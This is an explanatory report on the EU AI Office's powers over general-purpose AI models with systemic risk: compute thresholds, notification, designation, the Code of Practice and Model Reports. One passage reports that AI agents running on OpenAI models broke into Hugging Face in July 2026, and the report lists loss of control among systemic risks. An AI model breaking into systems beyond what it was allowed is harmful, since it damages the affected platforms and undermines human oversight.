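# The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

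## The law, the office that applies it, and what notification and approval mean

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers products, such as a tool that sorts job applications or a system that scores borrowers. Chapter V covers the large models that companies use to build such products, and it puts the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable models. A single authority, the AI Office of the European Commission, supervises those developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand their documents, test their models, require them to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. Developers that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

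### Why the Act covers models as well as products

The Act's rules for AI products depend on how a product is used, so its risk level can't be determined without knowing what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as credit scoring or robot-assisted surgery, down to uses with little or no risk.

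The same general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about virology, and many companies may build it into products that its developer never sees. Those products may inherit any dangerous ability the model has, and the developer is usually in the best position to find it and deal with it. The Act therefore has a separate chapter, Chapter V, for general-purpose models. It distinguishes the trained model from the finished product, which it calls an "AI system". For example, a chatbot is an AI system, and Chapter V covers the model underneath it.

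Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition applies whether the developer offers the model for download or through an online interface, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model counts if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or elementary steps of arithmetic) (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025, reproducing the Commission's announcement).

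The heaviest duties apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for systemic risk. First, the risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the things people build with it.

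"High-impact capabilities" are defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A harm that any small model could cause just as easily therefore falls outside the definition of systemic risk, however serious it is, because it is not specific to those capabilities. The standard also changes as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, acknowledged that the models in this class may change over time; at that point a handful of companies developed such models. To avoid case-by-case disputes over the comparison, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

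The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks: AI that escapes human control, contributions to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and accidents, large-scale manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that experts saw the episode as both a loss of control and a cyberattack.

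The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A firm that commissions a model and brands it as its own is therefore the provider. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time, and "making available" covers any supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. A Californian company that offers its model to users in Lyon as part of its business has therefore placed it on the market, even if it charges nothing. This happens only once for each model, so there is a definite date when the model enters the EU market. Much of the argument about approval concerns a provider's obligations to the authorities before that date.

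A company that keeps its model in-house and sells only a chatbot built on it is still subject to Chapter V. This case is covered in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, the recital says that once a provider puts its own model into its own system and offers that system on the market, the model counts as on the market too. The recital exempts a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. It is stricter about systemic-risk models.

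### Who does what

Article 88, which RGPD's *Article 88* page prints in full, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 3(47) describes the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not an independent agency, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. Any formal decision a provider receives about its model is therefore a Commission decision, whichever team drafted it.

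That team is small. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In July 2026 the Omnibus, the amending law formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), added a line to Article 64 that the Office is to have adequate resources. This is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual budget.

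The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states and has an advisory role on models. The AI Office consults it before testing a model under Article 92. Under Article 56(6), as amended by the Omnibus, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code of practice covers the duties in the Act. That is a strong phrase in EU law, but it does not give the Board a veto. The code in question is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code from here on), a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply.

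The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts, provides technical advice. According to the European Commission, it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it identifies a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), called the Implementing Regulation below, sets procedural rules for model evaluations and fines. It allows the Commission to appoint panel members to test a model on its behalf without an open call for candidates.

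Only the Commission supervises models. National market surveillance authorities police AI products, and if one of them needs something from a model's provider to do this, Article 88(2) lets it ask the Commission to use the Commission's powers where that is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office also polices some products itself, mainly those built on the provider's own model, under separate rules. Christoph sees having a single enforcer for models as an advantage over EU data protection law, which national authorities enforce in 27 countries. Some of those authorities have been criticized for having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently.

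### The dates

Under Article 113, the duties began to apply exactly a year before the powers to enforce them. According to AKOS's *General about the AI Act*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, Chapter V applied from 2 August 2025, together with the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101 on fines for model providers. Provisions without their own date applied from 2 August 2026. These included the powers in Chapter IX to request documents, test models and require measures. Some reports in 2025 assumed that the powers had started with the duties, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that they should not yet apply in full.

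For twelve months, then, a provider that ignored Chapter V was breaking the law, but the Commission had no formal way to compel it to comply. Providers were already required to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, but beyond that the Commission relied on cooperation. Its guidance, as reproduced on Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, was that providers should "informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that under this arrangement the Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It adds that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. Soares names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among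 the signatories; Elon Musk's AI business signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. It is hard to tell from outside how much the dialogues changed, since the only account of them is the Commission's own.

The Commission has also played down the change on 2 August 2026. It still calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough, although the first formal requests for information went out that same month. The Implementing Regulation entered into force on 10 August, shortly after the powers it regulates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

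Under Article 111(3), as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* page, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time applies to each model, not to the company as a whole. A developer that released one model in May 2025 and its successor in October 2025 has until August 2027 to bring the first into compliance, but the successor had to comply from its first day on the market.

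The EU's Omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk products until December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments to Article 113 did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models.

### Notification, standstill and approval

Some laws require a company to deal with an authority before it acts. These laws differ greatly in what the company must wait for, and people often confuse the different arrangements.

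Notification is a duty to tell the authority something without having to wait for its answer. The EU generally regulates cosmetics this way. Before a company sells a new face cream, it must enter the product's details in a Commission database, and it may then start selling immediately. If the cream later turns out to be harmful, the authorities can order it off the shelves.

A standstill is a period after notification during which the notifier may not proceed. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must file with the antitrust authorities and then wait, usually for thirty days. During that time, the authorities can ask for more information, which extends the wait, or go to court to stop the deal. If they do nothing, the companies may merge when the period ends, without needing approval.

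Under pre-market approval, a company needs an authority's permission before it can sell a product. For example, a company may not sell a new medicine in the EU until an authority has examined the evidence and granted a marketing authorisation. The company must make the case for authorisation, and if the authority does not respond, the medicine stays off the market.

An authority that only receives notifications may still have strong powers afterwards, as in the face cream example. The three arrangements differ in who has to act before the product goes on sale and in what happens if the authority does nothing.

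### The procedure, step by step

The table follows a systemic-risk model from the first calculation to the Court. Christoph describes the requests for information, evaluations and measures as powers designed to escalate in sequence, and the rows keep that order. A real case does not have to follow that order and can end at any row. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may use all of those powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, meaning talks with the provider about its tests and safeguards, before requesting access to a model and before requesting measures.

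| Step | Article | Who acts | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 51 | Provider | Work out whether training compute passes 10^25 FLOP |
| Notification | 52 | Provider | Tell the Commission that the model meets the threshold, or will meet it |
| Designation (a decision that a model counts as a systemic-risk model) | 51, 52 and Annex XIII | Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel | Take on the systemic-risk duties; it may ask for a reassessment later |
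| Continuing duties | 53, 55 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack |
| Monitoring and alerts | 89, 90 | AI Office; scientific panel; companies that build on the model, which may complain | Nothing yet |
| Request for information | 91 | Commission | Supply correct and complete documents or answers in the time set |
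| Evaluation | 92; Implementing Regulation, 2 to 4 | AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Give access to the model, which can include source code |
| Measures | 93 | Commission | Comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model; it may offer binding commitments on a systemic risk |
| Interim measure (an urgent order before any final finding) | Implementing Regulation, 5(3) | Commission | Obey the order, which can keep the model off the market |
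| Proceedings for a fine | 101(2); Implementing Regulation, 5 to 9 | Commission | Nothing compulsory; it may answer the preliminary findings in writing, with at least 21 days to do so |
| Fine | 101(1) | Commission | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Court review | 101(5) | Court of Justice of the European Union | Bring an action if it wants the fine cancelled or reduced |

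## Working out whether a model crosses the threshold, and notifying it

A model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Providers have to check this threshold themselves, usually before training starts. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

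The test in Article 51 is what a model can do, assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission may specify these in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under a power in the law. For now it relies on compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are harder to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

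The Commission's guidelines require notification in fewer cases than the Act does. Article 52(1) obliges a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The Commission currently recognises a duty to notify only when the model's own training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or when a company modifies another provider's systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the modified model. On this reading, a developer that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission, although its model would arguably meet the legal condition, and the Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

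### Estimating the compute

Almost every general-purpose model today is a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a language model on text that they have split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and then a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass roughly four. This gives the formula in the guidelines:

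C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Take a provider that plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The planned model would use 3.6 times the threshold compute. Training on each token takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold after 10^25 ÷ (2.4 × 10^12), or about 4.2 trillion tokens, which is 28% of the way through the run.

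The formula works for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps process every token. But many developers build mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the parameters, so using the total number of parameters in the formula would overstate the compute. Providers of these models can instead use the general method behind the formula and multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass.

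The guidelines also offer a method that starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they reach. In one of its worked examples, the Commission takes 989 trillion FLOP per second as the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip and assumes that the chip reaches half of it. If the provider above has 10,000 H100s performing at that level, the run will take about 84 days and the model will cross the threshold on day 24. A provider that adds or removes chips during the run calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

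The provider may use either method, or any other, as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that means a true figure between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25, so the whole range is above the threshold. The margin matters for models near the threshold. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 is below it, but the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission does not ask for a notice in that case, but it expects the provider to record its assumptions and uncertainties and to closely track the compute it actually uses.

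### What counts as training compute

The example covers only the main training run, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines list common examples of compute to include and exclude, though the exclusions may change as technology evolves.

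| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning after the main run | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-written) training data that is not public, including samples that the provider throws away | Yes |
| Training the weights (the values of the parameters) of other models that the provider merges into the new model or starts it from | Yes |
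| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that serve only to diagnose problems | No |
| Exploratory research that leads to better training methods, and failed data experiments whose results the provider discards | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one | No |
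| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by switching to the less precise arithmetic that modern chips offer.

The compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. But half a trillion of those tokens were the best of 5 trillion that the company generated with an older in-house model of the same size. Generating text needs only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the 5 trillion tokens took another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. All of that compute counts, including the compute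 used for the nine-tenths of the tokens that the company discarded. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, so the company has to notify.

The exclusion for distillation has the opposite effect. A developer might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and then 10^24 FLOP to train a small one to imitate it. Only the 10^24 FLOP counts towards the small model's total, plus the compute used to generate any non-public training text with the large model. The small model could have much of the large one's ability and still be far below the threshold. In that case, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk.

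Providers also need to know what counts as a single model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. A company that keeps improving a released model should therefore keep adding the compute it uses to the model's total, since the model may cross the threshold while it is on the market. The Commission's view goes somewhat further than recital 111, which refers to work to improve the model before deployment.

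### Why the two weeks can start before training does

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The provider of a large model nearly always knows beforehand that the model will meet it, because a company has to reserve chips, settle the model's size and collect the data before a big training run, and those choices largely fix the compute. Recital 112 makes the same observation and concludes that providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

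The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate reaches 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, a notice may be due before the provider is certain, as soon as it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model settles its plans on 1 March and starts training on 1 May. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. On the hardware assumptions above, the model crosses the threshold around 24 May and the run ends around 24 July. The Commission therefore hears about the model almost seven weeks before training starts and ten weeks before the model reaches 10^25 FLOP. Even if the provider puts off its estimate until the day training starts, the notice is due by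 15 May, before the model crosses the threshold.

A company that expects to use 7 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify at the start. If it decides halfway through training to add several trillion tokens, or a long round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and this would take the total past 10^25, the two-week notification period starts when the company can foresee that. Someone in the company therefore has to keep a running total of compute and know about such decisions when they are made.

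Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025. If a provider had by then trained a systemic-risk model for release after that date, or was training or planning one, the Commission expected the provider to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025.

### What the notice contains, and what it does not trigger

The notice can be short, since the model may not exist yet. Article 52(1) requires the information necessary to show that the model meets the requirement. The European Commission takes this to mean, in particular, the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission does not list test results or safety plans.

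Providers file the notice through EU SEND, a platform for sending confidential documents to the AI Office. They also use it to request reassessment and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's page on the guidelines.

A provider may carry on training the same day it files the notice. Article 52 sets no waiting period, gives the Commission no deadline for a reply, and does not make the model's release depend on an answer. In the terms used earlier, this is a notification without a standstill. If the Commission does not reply, the provider still has all the duties of the systemic-risk class, and it cannot cite the lack of a reply as evidence that the model is safe or that its safeguards are adequate.

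### Arguing that the model does not belong in the class

Under Article 52(2), a provider can send arguments with its notice that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the requirement. The provider has to show this, and Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the arguments if they are not "sufficiently substantiated".

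The more natural argument is that the model took a lot of compute to train but is not among the most advanced. The provider might have trained it inefficiently, or on data that did little to improve its capabilities. The European Commission will ask whether the evidence is strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. It expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data, expected tools and context length (how much text the model can handle at once). It will also consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 10^26.

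The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as models improve. In principle this helps providers whose models cross 10^25 FLOP when the leading models are far above it. But it is hard to use for a provider that notifies before training, because it has to argue from predictions about its own model and about how advanced other models will be.

It is less clear whether a provider can concede that its model is highly capable and still avoid having it classified as posing systemic risk. Article 51(1)(a) classifies a model on its capabilities alone. However, the definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread along the value chain, and Article 52(2) would make little sense if capability alone decided classification. The Commission accepts that highly capable models "typically" present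 systemic risks and that there may be exceptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also allows a provider to argue that its model lacks such capabilities or that it presents no systemic risk "for other reasons".

The guidelines do not let a provider claim the exception by arguing that it has made the model safe, which is the argument it is most likely to make. Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent, but a filter blocks those answers. The Commission's position is that the model still poses the risk, and that the filter is one of the measures the provider must take anyway under Article 55. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could leave the class by pointing to its safeguards and would then have no duty under that article to maintain them. But it leaves very little room for the exception. The argument would have to concern some feature of the model itself,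 and the guidelines give no example of one that would succeed.

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument that the model doesn't present systemic risk. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, the provider receives a draft of the decision and may comment on it and see the file. If the Commission does reject it, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, so a provider that waited to comply has been in breach. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. The Commission may also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

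### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a note by an American law firm, mentions the number of parameters, data set size, training compute and modalities (the types of input and output the model handles). The annex also covers benchmark results and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users is also a criterion. The Commission may update these criteria by delegated act.

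It can also designate a model that the provider should have notified and did not. The practical difference between the two kinds of designation lies in the date from which the provider has to comply:

| How the model enters the class | When the systemic-risk duties begin | What the provider can do under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Its compute passes 10^25 FLOP | When it passes the threshold | Send arguments with the notice |
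| The Commission designates it under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Ask for a reassessment after six months |
| The Commission designates it because the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition, which may be long before the decision | Nothing specific; the provider also risks a fine |

A request for reassessment must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. Disagreeing with the original decision is not enough. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider may make a new request after another six months.

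Article 52(5) offers this route only to models designated under Annex XIII. A model that entered the class through the compute threshold has no equivalent, even though the case for keeping it there may well weaken over time. A model that was among the best in 2025 may look ordinary by 2028, but its compute will still be above 10^25.

The Commission has been able to designate models, and to accept or reject providers' arguments, since 2 August 2025. The rest of the enforcement regime came later, and the Commission could not issue fines until a year after that date.

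### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The European Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

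For the example model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or another 5 trillion tokens of training. A bank that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents uses 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of a percent of the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come close to a third.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. For a model classified as systemic-risk because it passed 10^25 FLOP, this substitute is always lower than a third of its actual compute, so a modifier gains no advantage from not knowing the original figure.

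A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond this point becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It has to notify the Commission and meet the other obligations for providers of such models, though its technical documentation need only cover the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface, it can be unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified it. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights.

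The one-third rule is easy to apply and spares small companies a great deal of paperwork, but it is weaker as a measure of risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which could make it considerably more dangerous even if the modifier uses far less than a third of the original compute. The rule is also awkward when two companies cross the threshold only in combination. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the second company has added less than a third of the original compute. Neither company appears to owe a notice. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third figure is only an indicator.

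### How well the threshold picks out dangerous models

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it as practical because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that providers can work out fairly easily. Providers can also work it out before training, which is impossible with a benchmark score. Rules that require notification before training need a measure of this kind.

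The Commission has also commissioned work on alternatives. The Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six of their studies in October 2025. One deals with compute thresholds. Others propose ways to identify high-impact capabilities, to use a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk, and to decide from changes in behaviour whether a modified model counts as new. The last proposal would address the fine-tuning problem more directly than the one-third rule does. The studies informed the guidelines but have no legal force. The Commission would have to adopt a delegated act to change the threshold.

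Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a more basic criticism in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They see no reason why the Act should treat large-scale manipulation or discrimination as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They borrow the term from finance, where it describes failures that spread from one institution to the next, as they did in 2008. Because the institutions are connected, a fairly ordinary one can bring down the rest. Similarly, a modest model that many employers and lenders use could spread the same bias through all of their decisions, while a model that took enormous compute may pose little risk of this kind if hardly anyone uses it. They also point to research suggesting that reinforcement learning and more efficient training have weakened the link between compute and capability.

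The Commission can address the point about efficiency by changing the threshold or adding benchmarks. The larger objection is to the definition in Article 3, which only the EU's legislators can rewrite. Designation partly answers this objection, since Article 51(1)(b) refers to a model's impact as well as its capabilities, and Annex XIII includes reach. Hacker and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because the standard for comparison is still the most advanced models. Their approach would extend the law to every widely used model, and so to many more companies, but the AI Office has only a few dozen people to supervise them.

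ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Researchers can use this to design vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues worry in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) that it could also help someone design a pathogen. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological models add much to the real-world danger.

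Their legal argument does not depend on resolving that disagreement. Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model. Recital 98 suggests that ESM3 might qualify as general-purpose, because it associates generality with at least a billion parameters and large amounts of data, but the examples in Recital 99 are text, audio, images and video. The guidelines follow the narrower reading. Besides 10^23 FLOP, their rule of thumb requires the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins and does none of this. Yet Annex XIII includes biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission should consider when it designates a model. The legislators seem to have had models like ESM3 in mind, but the Commission can't apply that criterion to a model that fails the general-purpose test. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that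 the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

One of their figures looks wrong, which affects their argument. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version, which anyone can download, and conclude that even this version is ten times the 10^23 mark. But they also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. Under the Commission's formula, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the mark. The higher figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, far better. The downloadable version therefore probably fails both parts of the rule of thumb, compute and language, while the largest fails only on language. Even the largest reaches only about a tenth of the 10^25 threshold.

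Designation is still possible. The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions, and a model that misses it still counts as general-purpose if it meets the definition in Article 3. The Commission would have to accept that designing, completing and annotating proteins amounts to a wide range of distinct tasks. Its own examples weigh against that, since they exclude models that can only play chess, transcribe speech or simulate physical systems. But the Commission wrote the guidelines and could change this part of them without new legislation.

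### Whether a public list exists

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no deadline for publishing the first list.

Unofficial websites' claim that a list of models appeared in May 2026 is unconfirmed. The European Commission page with the text of Article 52, current to 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but to no list. At the end of July, the Commission announced the start of enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported what the Commission had published to coincide with the announcement. It mentioned a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of models. A list could still exist elsewhere on the Commission's site.

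The same sources mention no model that the European Commission has designated and no delegated act that changes the threshold. The Commission's undated FAQ gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's page flags amended passages and shows none in Article 52, so the Omnibus did not change that article either.

A provider's duties do not depend on the list, because a model is in the class from the moment it passes 10^25 FLOP. The list matters more to outsiders, such as a company choosing a model to build on or a researcher checking who has notified. Without it, they have to rely on estimates of training compute and on what providers choose to disclose.

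## What the AI Office sees before release, and whether unreleased models are covered

The notice under Article 52 gives the AI Office little more than an estimate of training compute. The Office gets test results and descriptions of safeguards mainly through the Code, which sets out documents and deadlines for meeting the duties in Article 55. The most important document is the Model Report, in which a signatory describes a model's systemic risks, tests and mitigations. The signatory must finish the report before release, but the AI Office may not see it until the day of release or, in some cases, up to three weeks later.

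### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. Under point (a), it must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model do something dangerous. Point (b) requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use. Under point (c), it must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, for example to prevent theft of the weights.

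Of these four duties, only incident reporting requires the provider to send the AI Office anything without being asked. Article 53 also requires technical documentation, which for a systemic-risk model includes evaluation results and a description of the adversarial testing, but the provider has to hand it over only when the AI Office asks. A company that fully complied with the Act but hadn't signed the Code could therefore release a model before the AI Office had seen any test results.

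### How the Code turns the duties into documents

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory first writes a safety framework, a general document on how it handles systemic risk. The framework lists the risk levels the company recognises, the safeguards each level calls for, when during development it will run tests, and who is responsible. The company must also estimate in the framework when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached.

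During development, the signatory runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment. It identifies the model's systemic risks, and must always consider loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already completed the process, or the signatory looked early enough and found nobody qualified.

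The Model Report describes the model, how the company trained it, the risks, the evaluations and the safeguards, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. This lets the AI Office check a small part of the raw material as well as the company's summary.

| Document | Deadline for the signatory |
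|---|---|
| Safety framework | Confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release; send it within five business days of confirming it |
| Model Report | Finish it before release and send it by the time of release |
| Model Report with an extension | Send an interim report without delay, and the full report within 15 business days of release |
| Updated Model Report | Send it within five business days of confirming the update; for the signatory's most capable models on the market, update at least every six months, with some exceptions |
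| First incident report | Send it 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |
| Later incident reports | Send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution |

The extension is available only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The interim report must already contain the signatory's reasons for going ahead, so the AI Office waits mainly for the evidence behind them.

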